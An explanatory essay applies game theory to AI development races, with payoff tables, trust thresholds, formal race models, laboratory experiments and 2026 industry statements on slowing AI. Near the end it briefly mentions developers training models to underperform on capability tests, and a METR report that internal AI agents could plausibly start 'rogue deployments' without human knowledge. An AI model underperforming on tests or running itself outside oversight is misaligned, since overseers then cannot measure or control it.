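# How to turn an AI development race into a coordination problem that can be solved

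## What it means for a race to be solvable

In an AI development race, companies or countries try to build more capable AI systems sooner than their rivals. The money and time a developer spends on testing, security and studying possible harms could have been spent on getting ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can push companies to invest less in safety than they would prefer. They class this as a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it gains by not cooperating, so the race can continue even if nobody in it wants it.

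Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It provides a precise way to ask whether an AI development race can end in restraint, and what would have to change first.

### Payoffs

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means keeping to an agreed limit on AI releases or on the speed or scale of development, or doing an agreed amount of safety work. Racing, or defecting, means exceeding that limit or cutting that safety work to get ahead. Each developer's payoff depends on both choices. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

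| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 60, 60 | 10, 75 |
| **A races** | 75, 10 | 35, 35 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A payoff stands for everything a developer cares about in an outcome, including profit, reputation, its staff's conscience and the chance of a disaster. So a company whose leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe can still have payoffs like these.

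Four letters can stand for the payoffs in any such table. A developer gets *a* if both restrain (60), *b* if it alone restrains (10), *c* if it alone races (75) and *d* if both race (35). Two differences between these payoffs are very important. The gain from defecting, *c* minus *a*, is what a developer gains by racing when the other restrains, here 15. The loss from restraining alone, *d* minus *b*, is what it loses by restraining when the other races, here 25.

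### Why both developers race

If B restrains, A gets 60 by restraining and 75 by racing. If B races, A gets 10 by restraining and 35 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is its dominant choice. The same is true for B, so both race and get 35 each, although they would each have gotten 60 if both had restrained.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in the table is for both developers to race. If both restrain, either one gains 15 by switching to racing. If only one restrains, it gains 25 by switching. If both race, a developer that switches alone drops from 35 to 10.

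This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the dominant strategy, meaning that each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both restrained themselves. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers in separate cells who face the same problem, with confessing in place of racing and silence in place of restraint. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker later supplied the story.

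The argument holds even if the developers understand each other's wishes and are not hostile, and each needs to know only its own payoffs. Talking does not help much. If B promises to restrain and A believes it, A still does best by racing, for a payoff of 75. This result depends largely on the absence of binding agreements, a condition of the games that interested Flood and Dresher.

The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to set out the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence, which it disputes, and warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The sizes of the payoffs matter once somebody has to set a fine or judge how likely a rival is to keep its word.

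Both developers must prefer joint restraint to joint racing, or there is nothing to coordinate on. In a single round of the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development yields 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development yields 1 and 0.6. Unsafe play is dominant, and two unsafe players also get more than two safe ones, a structure that game theorists call Deadlock. Over the whole race, however, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 in total, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, joint safety is worth more and the game becomes a real dilemma.

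### The stag hunt and chicken

Changing one payoff can turn the running example into a different game. Suppose the payoff from racing alone is 50 instead of 75, perhaps because customers avoid a developer that cuts safety work. If B restrains, A now gets 60 by restraining and 50 by racing, so restraint is A's best reply. If B races, A's payoffs are unchanged and its best reply is still to race. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race.

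This is a stag hunt, or assurance game. In the fable, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. *The Stag Hunt*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, also counts games in which the hare hunter's payoff depends somewhat on the other's choice, because the tension between risk and mutual benefit remains. The altered example fits this looser definition, since the payoff from racing is 50 or 35 depending on what the other side does.

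Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which both restrain, but they may not reach it. If A thinks B is equally likely to restrain or race, restraining is worth 35 to A on average (half of 60 plus half of 10) and racing is worth 42.5. A therefore races, even though it would restrain if it were sure B would too. A's trust threshold is how confident it must be that B will restrain before restraint is worthwhile.

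The game changes if joint racing is worth 5 to each developer instead of the 35 in the original table, because two reckless developers together make a disaster likely. If B restrains, A still does better by racing (75) than by restraining (60). But if B races, A now does better by restraining (10) than by racing (5). This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. It has two equilibria in which neither developer chooses at random, and in both, one developer races and the other restrains.

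| Game | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60 | 10 | 75 | 35 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | 60 | 10 | 50 | 35 | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | 60 | 10 | 75 | 5 | Race | Restrain | One races, the other restrains |

Measures that build trust can backfire in Chicken. Askell and colleagues note that in games of this type, the more confident a party is that the other will cooperate, the less incentive it has to cooperate itself. With the numbers above, A shows restraint only if it puts the chance of B's restraint below one in four, so evidence of B's trustworthiness that raises A's estimate above that level would make A race.

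A policy can also create a game of chicken by accident. Suppose a government compensates any developer that restrains alone, raising *b* from 10 to 40, and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Restraint is now the best reply to racing, since 40 is more than 35. But racing is still the best reply to restraint, so the likely result is that one developer races while the other restrains and collects the subsidy.

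Decisions in the same industry may have different structures. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on game theory, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and brinkmanship with chicken.

### Three results to aim at

Askell and colleagues use "solve" to mean transforming the situation into one in which mutual cooperation is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists object to talk of solving a prisoner's dilemma at all, because joint cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game. They are right about the game as it stands. Two developers who face the payoffs 60, 10, 75 and 35 only once, with no means of binding themselves, will both race if they choose rationally. A measure therefore has to change the game or add something to it.

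The least demanding solution makes mutual restraint one of two equilibria. Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 20 on any developer that races. Racing alone now yields 55, and joint racing yields 15 each. A developer that expects the other to restrain itself does better by doing the same (60 instead of 55), but one that expects the other to race still does better by racing (15 instead of 10). The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each developer still needs assurance that the other will hold back, through inspection, public commitments or some other means, before it can sensibly do so itself.

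A more ambitious aim is to make restraint dominant, meaning that it is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 30, racing alone yields 45 and joint racing yields 5. Restraint is then the best reply to both restraint (60 against 45) and racing (10 against 5), so a developer can restrain without predicting what its rival will do. In the original table, a developer gains 15 by racing against a restrained rival and loses 25 by restraining against a racing one. A penalty above 15 is therefore enough to make restraint the best reply to restraint, but the penalty must exceed 25 to make restraint dominant.

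An outside body can also enforce a promise without changing the original payoffs. Both developers agree to restrain, and a court or agency can detect a breach and stop it, for example by halting a training run. Each developer would still prefer to race alone and get 75, but the enforcer prevents that. Each also has a reason to want the enforcer, because a binding promise brings it 60 instead of 35, provided that neither is bound until both have agreed. This approach overlaps with penalties, since a fine for breaking a promise also changes a payoff. But setting a penalty requires an estimate of what racing is worth to the developers, while stopping breaches depends on seeing them in time.

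Repetition can sometimes produce the first of these results without any outside body. Suppose the developers play the original game repeatedly, and each restrains until the other races, then races in every later round. A developer that defects gains 15 once and loses 25 in every later round, because it gets 35 instead of 60. If the chance of another round is always at least 37.5 per cent, a developer gains nothing overall by defecting. Racing in every round remains an equilibrium, so the repeated game resembles a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues conclude that single-round examples tend to make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak, but they add that if AI progress is extremely rapid, development may be closer to a game that the parties play only once.

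Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in continuous time. Two profit-maximising firms each choose a development speed between zero and one. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk never falls as capability moves further above the threshold.

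If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from a level start is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. At high risk, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing at full speed does not, which resembles dominance, although the formal condition is different. Faster safety progress and greater patience about future profits both favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes abandoning restraint more attractive. Because the model includes no government, it gives some reason to think that self-interest can sustain restraint, but only where the firms expect to suffer from the disaster themselves and take the risk seriously.

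All three results count as solvable because each gives the developers a way to reach joint restraint and keep to it. None guarantees that they will actually restrain themselves, which is what "solved" would mean. In a stag hunt, two nervous developers can keep racing even after every payoff has been corrected. An enforced promise holds only while the enforcer notices breaches and acts on them. Even dominance assumes that a developer understands its own payoffs, and Askell and colleagues observe that a company could fail to foresee the effects of low safety spending and so defect unintentionally.

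Other industries suggest that this distinction matters in practice. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early and compete to do so, but they don't all race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

### Restraint by degrees

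A two-by-two table includes only two choices, restraint and racing, but real developers choose how much to test, how long to wait before release and how fast to scale up. Each possible limit has its own four payoffs, so the same two developers may have a solvable problem at a mild limit and an unsolvable one at a strict limit. A developer acting alone might lose very little by holding a model back for two more weeks of testing, but could lose its place in the market by going a year without training. The problem is also harder to solve if an agreement does not make clear what counts as a breach, because rivals then have no clear point at which to respond.

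In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the middle ground. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this, without halting model training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues for a slower pace but calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable.

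Developers can cooperate on safety, for example by accepting the same tests before release, and still compete on price and quality and for customers and research staff. This matters because competition between companies often benefits everyone else. A price war is a collective action problem for the firms in it, but it is good for their customers. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect established firms and their profits. Whether a particular measure deserves that criticism depends largely on which kind of competition it restricts.

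### If coming first is worth little

Everything so far assumes that coming first is valuable. This assumption puts *c* above *a* and *b* below *d*. There are ordinary commercial reasons to believe it. A leader can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before others do. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, with no finishing line, and that companies in such a contest still have an incentive to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small.

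Late entrants have advantages too. They can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Some business research finds that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. Askell and colleagues accept that their assumption may be false for AI, and describe their analysis as covering more pessimistic scenarios. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that people may overestimate the upside of racing.

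Suppose that coming first is worth so little that racing alone has a payoff of 55 and restraining alone has a payoff of 40, with the other payoffs unchanged. Restraint is then dominant, and penalties for racing are unnecessary. If only the payoff for racing alone changes, the game is a stag hunt, and assurance that others will restrain may be enough. But developers act on what they believe the payoffs are, so a company convinced that the winner takes everything will race even if the prize is modest. Better evidence about the value of a lead might then do more than a fine.

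### Why the question is practical in 2026

Leading developers now say publicly that they want a slower pace and cannot achieve it alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure", and Axios called their position a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Of the three steps that Amodei proposed in September, Anthropic committed to one by itself, giving outside evaluators lasting access to the company; the other two need coordination across the industry and between governments. Anthropic has since delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in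 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the day Amodei published that passage, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while crediting competition with driving progress. Developers can evidently show some restraint on their own, but so far it has amounted to weeks.

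## Finding out what keeps developers racing

Some developers race only because they aren't sure that their rivals would hold back if they did. Others would race even if they were sure, because a lead is worth so much to them. Evidence of a rival's good intentions can stop the first group, but it makes no difference to the second. Anyone choosing a measure therefore needs to work out which payoff keeps developers from holding back, and how much it would have to change.

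### Five factors

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is a developer's belief about its rival, and the other four are payoffs as the developer sees them. In the table, *p* is the probability a developer assigns to its rival showing restraint.

| Factor | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer is confident that the other will restrain | High *p* |
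| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth a lot | High *a* (now 60) |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone does little damage | High *b* (now 10) |
| Low advantage | Racing alone brings little | Low *c* (now 75) |
| Shared downside | Joint racing is bad for both | Low *d* (now 35) |

One fact about an industry can affect several factors at once. Customers raise *a* and *b* if they pay more for safe products, and lower *c* and *d* if they pay less for unsafe ones. A close contest raises *c*, because a short burst of racing may be enough to take the lead. It also gives each developer more reason to suspect the other. OpenAI cited this kind of pressure in 2018 when it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Hostility between developers lowers *b*, because they mind losing to an enemy more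 than losing to a stranger.

Trust also depends on the payoffs. If A learns that B now has more to gain from restraint, A has better grounds to expect B to show it. Askell and colleagues point out that trust and suspicion, when visible, can each encourage more of the same.

### The trust threshold

Askell and colleagues assume that a developer restrains if restraint has the higher expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The condition is:

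*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

The left side is the expected value of restraining and the right side is the expected value of racing. Collecting the terms gives:

*p*·(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)·(*d* − *b*)

If *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, as in a stag hunt, restraint is worthwhile when:

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*))

The right side is the trust threshold. In the earlier stag hunt, with *c* at 50, it is 25 / (25 + 10), or about 71 per cent.

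In the original example, *a* − *c* is −15 and the formula gives 25/10, or 250 per cent, which is not a possible probability. Racing (35 + 40*p*) is worth more than restraint (10 + 50*p*) at every *p* from 0 to 1, so trust alone cannot end a prisoner's dilemma.

This calculation assumes that B's choice does not depend on A's. If B can see what A does and respond, A needs to estimate the probability that B will restrain separately for each of its own choices. Suppose A thinks B is 80 per cent likely to restrain if A does, but 20 per cent likely if A races. With the payoffs unchanged, restraint is then worth 50 to A and racing 43. *Against racing to AGI* relies on a similar link when it argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The strength of the link depends on how well B can notice and respond before A has collected most of its gain.

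### Changing one factor at a time

The next table changes one payoff at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Game | Restraint is worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or more trust | 60 | 10 | 75 | 35 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never |
| Raise *a* by 25 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 35 | Stag hunt | *p* is above 71% |
| Lower *c* by 25 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 35 | Stag hunt | *p* is above 71% |
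| Raise *b* by 30 | 60 | 40 | 75 | 35 | Chicken | *p* is below 25% |
| Lower *d* by 30 | 60 | 10 | 75 | 5 | Chicken | *p* is below 25% |

Raising *a* or lowering *c* by more than 15 produces a stag hunt, because 15 is the gain from defecting. Raising *b* or lowering *d* by more than 25 produces chicken, because 25 is the loss from restraining alone. Smaller changes leave the developers in a prisoner's dilemma. Changes only slightly above these amounts do not help much either. For example, if *c* falls by 16, the trust threshold is 96 per cent, which few rivals could meet.

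Changing *b* or *d* helps much more once *c* is below *a*. In the stag hunt with *c* at 50, raising *b* from 10 to 25 lowers the trust threshold from 71 to 50 per cent. The same increase in the original example achieves nothing. Some measures change two payoffs at once. A penalty for racing lowers *c* and *d*, and a payment from the winner to the loser lowers *c* and raises *b*.

A footnote in the paper by Askell and colleagues reverses two of these directions, listing the incentive to cooperate as rising when *c* increases and when *b* decreases. The paper's condition implies the opposite, since *b* favours restraint and *c* favours racing. The main list of factors is correct, so the footnote probably swaps the two letters by mistake.

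The same footnote's claim that the incentive rises with trust in every game except those like chicken also needs a qualification. Moving from no trust to complete trust changes the case for restraint by (*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*), which is 10 in the example. In a prisoner's dilemma where the gain from defecting exceeds the loss from restraining alone, that sum is negative, so more trust makes racing even more attractive.

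### When fear of disaster is enough

Developers who fear a catastrophe may still keep racing, because fear changes a developer's best choice only if the developer can reduce the danger by changing its own behaviour. Its ability to do so depends on how much danger one developer would create by racing alone.

Suppose new evidence reveals a danger that the payoffs in the example left out. Joint restraint is safe. If one developer races, each of the two suffers an expected loss of *x*, the probability of disaster multiplied by that developer's loss if disaster occurs. If both race, each suffers an expected loss of *y*. The payoffs become *a* = 60, *b* = 10 − *x*, *c* = 75 − *x* and *d* = 35 − *y*.

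| Loss if one races (*x*) | Loss if both race (*y*) | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 65 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 75 | 5 | Chicken |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | −30 | 35 | −5 | Stag hunt, with a threshold of 50% |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | −10 | 55 | −15 | Restraint is dominant |

In the top row, both developers know that racing together leaves them with 5 each instead of 60, and both still race. Fear gives a developer enough reason to hold back when its rival holds back only if a single racer is already dangerous enough to everyone, including itself, which here means *x* must exceed 15. When its rival races, fear is enough only if a second racer would add more than 25 to the danger. If one racer is enough to create all the danger, a developer that stops alone gives up its position without making anyone safer, so it still needs to trust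 its rival to stop too.

The risk of disaster at which racing alone becomes worse than developing safely depends on what a developer counts as a loss. Developing safely is worth 60, and racing alone is worth 75 if no disaster happens. If the developer counts a disaster as a loss of 150, the risk must be above 10 per cent. If its leaders care about everyone else who would be harmed and count the loss as 1,500, a risk above 1 per cent is enough. If the company counts only its own payoff, and would lose all of it, the risk must be above 20 per cent.

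In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where only the leading firm's capability creates danger, formulas give the risk needed to sustain joint pacing and to rule out full-speed racing. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate *β*, and safety advances at a speed *g*, where 1 is the top speed of development. The "effective hazard" is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. Firms that start level can keep pacing together only if this hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing at full speed stops being an equilibrium above (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these limits, both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. This range has a width of (1 − *g*)*β*, so it grows as each firm's progress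 does more harm to its rival's profit.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9, where the limits are 0.5 and 1. Against a rival that never slows down, a leader that paces until the rival catches up, and then races again, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing.

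*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model about trust. In this model, stopping is permanent, and the danger comes from developing the technology further, not from using what exists. A firm that expects its rival to stay where it is continues as long as its proportional profit growth exceeds the disaster rate. When the disaster rate is higher, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in certain disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms rarely race forever.

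In this model, faster news of a rival's stop can help or hinder a joint stop. A firm that will hear quickly can wait for confirmation before stopping, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and restore it only when detection becomes faster still.

Some writers think states are already in this situation. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing raises the risks of great-power conflict and loss of control so much that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. In the terms used here, they claim that *x* is large. Their conclusion depends on states believing this, and a state that thinks it can control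 what it builds will estimate *x* to be near zero.

### What rivals know about each other

Developers in these models either race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets them choose how much safety to give up, and examines how hostility and information affect that choice.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success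 is as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is easiest to see when no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *s*·*e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, all teams choose full safety.

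Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, where dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
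|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes every case safer, and more teams make every case in the table more dangerous. But extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that took large risks is then unlikely to win. In every case, complete ignorance of capabilities is safer than knowing more about them. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, however, publishing every team's capability is safer than having each team know only its own.

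Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, although this result could be read as an argument for it. The teams in their model also choose a safety level only once and cannot respond when a rival cuts corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms respond to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The two results concern different uses of information. A developer that knows whether a rival is keeping to a limit can respond to a breach, but one that knows only that a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Publishing a ranking of capabilities without checking developers' conduct could therefore do harm.

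### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have tested in the laboratory whether fear of a shared disaster makes people cooperate. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the participants, which makes the results easier to apply to other dangers.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which 400 students in Germany played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and give them to the group. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. Before deciding how many chips to give, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

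With a threshold of exactly 150, a fair share is 15 chips and costs €6. If the other nine players give their shares, a player who gives nothing saves €6 but causes the €15 loss. Each player therefore does best by giving if the others do, as with restraint in a stag hunt. If the threshold may lie anywhere from 100 to 200, one more €1 chip cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. With the €0.05 payment, that player gets back €0.20 of the €1, while the group as a whole gets €2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

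The students behaved largely as this reasoning predicts. Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster in 18 of 20 cases, and in both failures one player gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four. In some groups the size of the loss was also uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference.

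The next question was how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. A €1 chip costs its buyer a net €0.95 and lowers the chance of a €15 loss by one divided by the width of the possible range, so it is worth buying only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, some narrower than this and some wider, with ten groups of ten students for each.

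| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results in the top and bottom rows match those of the 2012 experiment so closely that they may come from the same groups, so they should not count as a replication. The rows in between are new evidence. They also show that honesty depended on incentives. Players from the same student population made the same kind of non-binding pledge, but kept it much less often when they stood to gain by breaking it.

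In both experiments people decided only once, but countries and companies can adjust as they learn more. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and lost 90 per cent of whatever was left if the group missed its threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received a warning that narrowed the range.

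Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90 per cent reached the $120 mark, compared with 30 per cent of those that did not know it. The rate was 40 per cent among groups warned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and 70 per cent among those given a narrower range of $108 to $132. The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the later rounds, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent is not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

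These experiments apply only partly to AI. The students knew that a threshold existed, what range it lay in and how much they would lose by crossing it. AI developers disagree about all three. A generous student could also make up for a selfish one, since only the group's total mattered. If the most advanced system creates the danger, one developer's restraint cannot offset another's racing. Both differences suggest that coordination would be harder for AI developers than it was for the students.

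The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that locating the threshold where danger begins matters more than describing how bad the danger would be. A test that shows which capability makes a system dangerous could change developers' incentives more than another warning about extinction, if little uncertainty remains. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

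### How people play an AI race

Experiments on AI races themselves are rarer. Fernández Domingos and Han paired 338 participants in an experiment whose payoffs the previous section described. In each round, unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps and safe development one step, and the player who was ahead at the end won a prize. A winner's maximum risk of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

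*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe development, and neither did their general attitude to risk. The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

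This fits the idea that many people will hold back if they expect others to, as in a stag hunt, but it is only weak evidence. The researchers found these patterns, which are associations and may not be causal, after their planned hypotheses had failed. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test fear of a shared disaster. The researchers recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they did not vary that pressure between groups, only the risk.

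Language models cannot simply replace human participants in such tests. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the two-player race with leading models as players and finds that they follow more extreme policies than people do. A measure that works on simulated companies may therefore fail on real ones.

### Judging real developers' payoffs

The simplest way to find out whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt is to ask them if they would hold back if everyone else did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to suggest that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.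 If so, *a* is already greater than *c*, and the firms lack assurance that their rivals will slow down too.

However, such answers are poor evidence by themselves. In the running example, A gets 75 instead of 35 if it can persuade B to restrain while A races. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has an incentive to talk as if it were in a stag hunt and would restrain if others did. It may also be sincere about a short pause but wrong about what it would do in a long one as its losses grew.

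Developers reveal more through actions that require a sacrifice. Anthropic decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that it considers holding back alone for that long no worse than racing. The decision doesn't show whether it would see a year's delay the same way. Willingness to be inspected is also informative. A developer that only wants assurance that others are holding back benefits from a system that lets all developers see what the others are doing, even if there is no penalty for a breach. One that plans to race while others hold back wants its rivals inspected, but not itself.

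## Defining restraint and checking that it is kept

Developers can inspect one another only if they have agreed on what counts as racing. An agreement has to specify what it limits, what brings the limit into force, what lifts it, and who decides. If any of this is left open, each developer can interpret it in its own favour. In the running example, a developer that uses such a gap to avoid the limit while its rival obeys gains 15.

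The condition for lifting a limit needs to be defined as carefully as the limit. A fixed date is easy to check, but the danger may not have passed by then. A safety milestone, such as a demonstrated ability to monitor a model, is more closely tied to the danger, but developers can dispute whether it has been met. A developer that judges its own progress also has a reason to declare the milestone met too early.

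### What to limit

| Limit on | How well it tracks danger | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Less and less well, as methods improve | Train more efficiently, or spend the compute after training |
| Release | Well for misuse by customers, badly for models in internal use | Keep the model in-house and use it there |
| Measured capability | Well, if the tests cover the dangerous abilities | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to underperform |
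| Automated AI research | Well for sudden acceleration | Dispute how much of the work AI did |

Compute, the calculation used to train a model, leaves traces in chips, power use and bills. But Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI relied on the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. By then, companies were getting gains from models that reason at length when used. A company can also advance the frontier with less compute than outsiders expect. A limit of 10²⁶ training operations would have missed most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that each took fewer operations than that to train, according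 to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Rivals can see at once when a developer breaks a limit on releases, because releases are public. But under such a limit, developers can keep building models they don't release. Anthropic's own charts, as 机器之心 describes them, include three models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released, and the November model scored well above its best public one. Unreleased models can be dangerous too. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined AI agents in use inside four leading companies. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not to make these highly robust.

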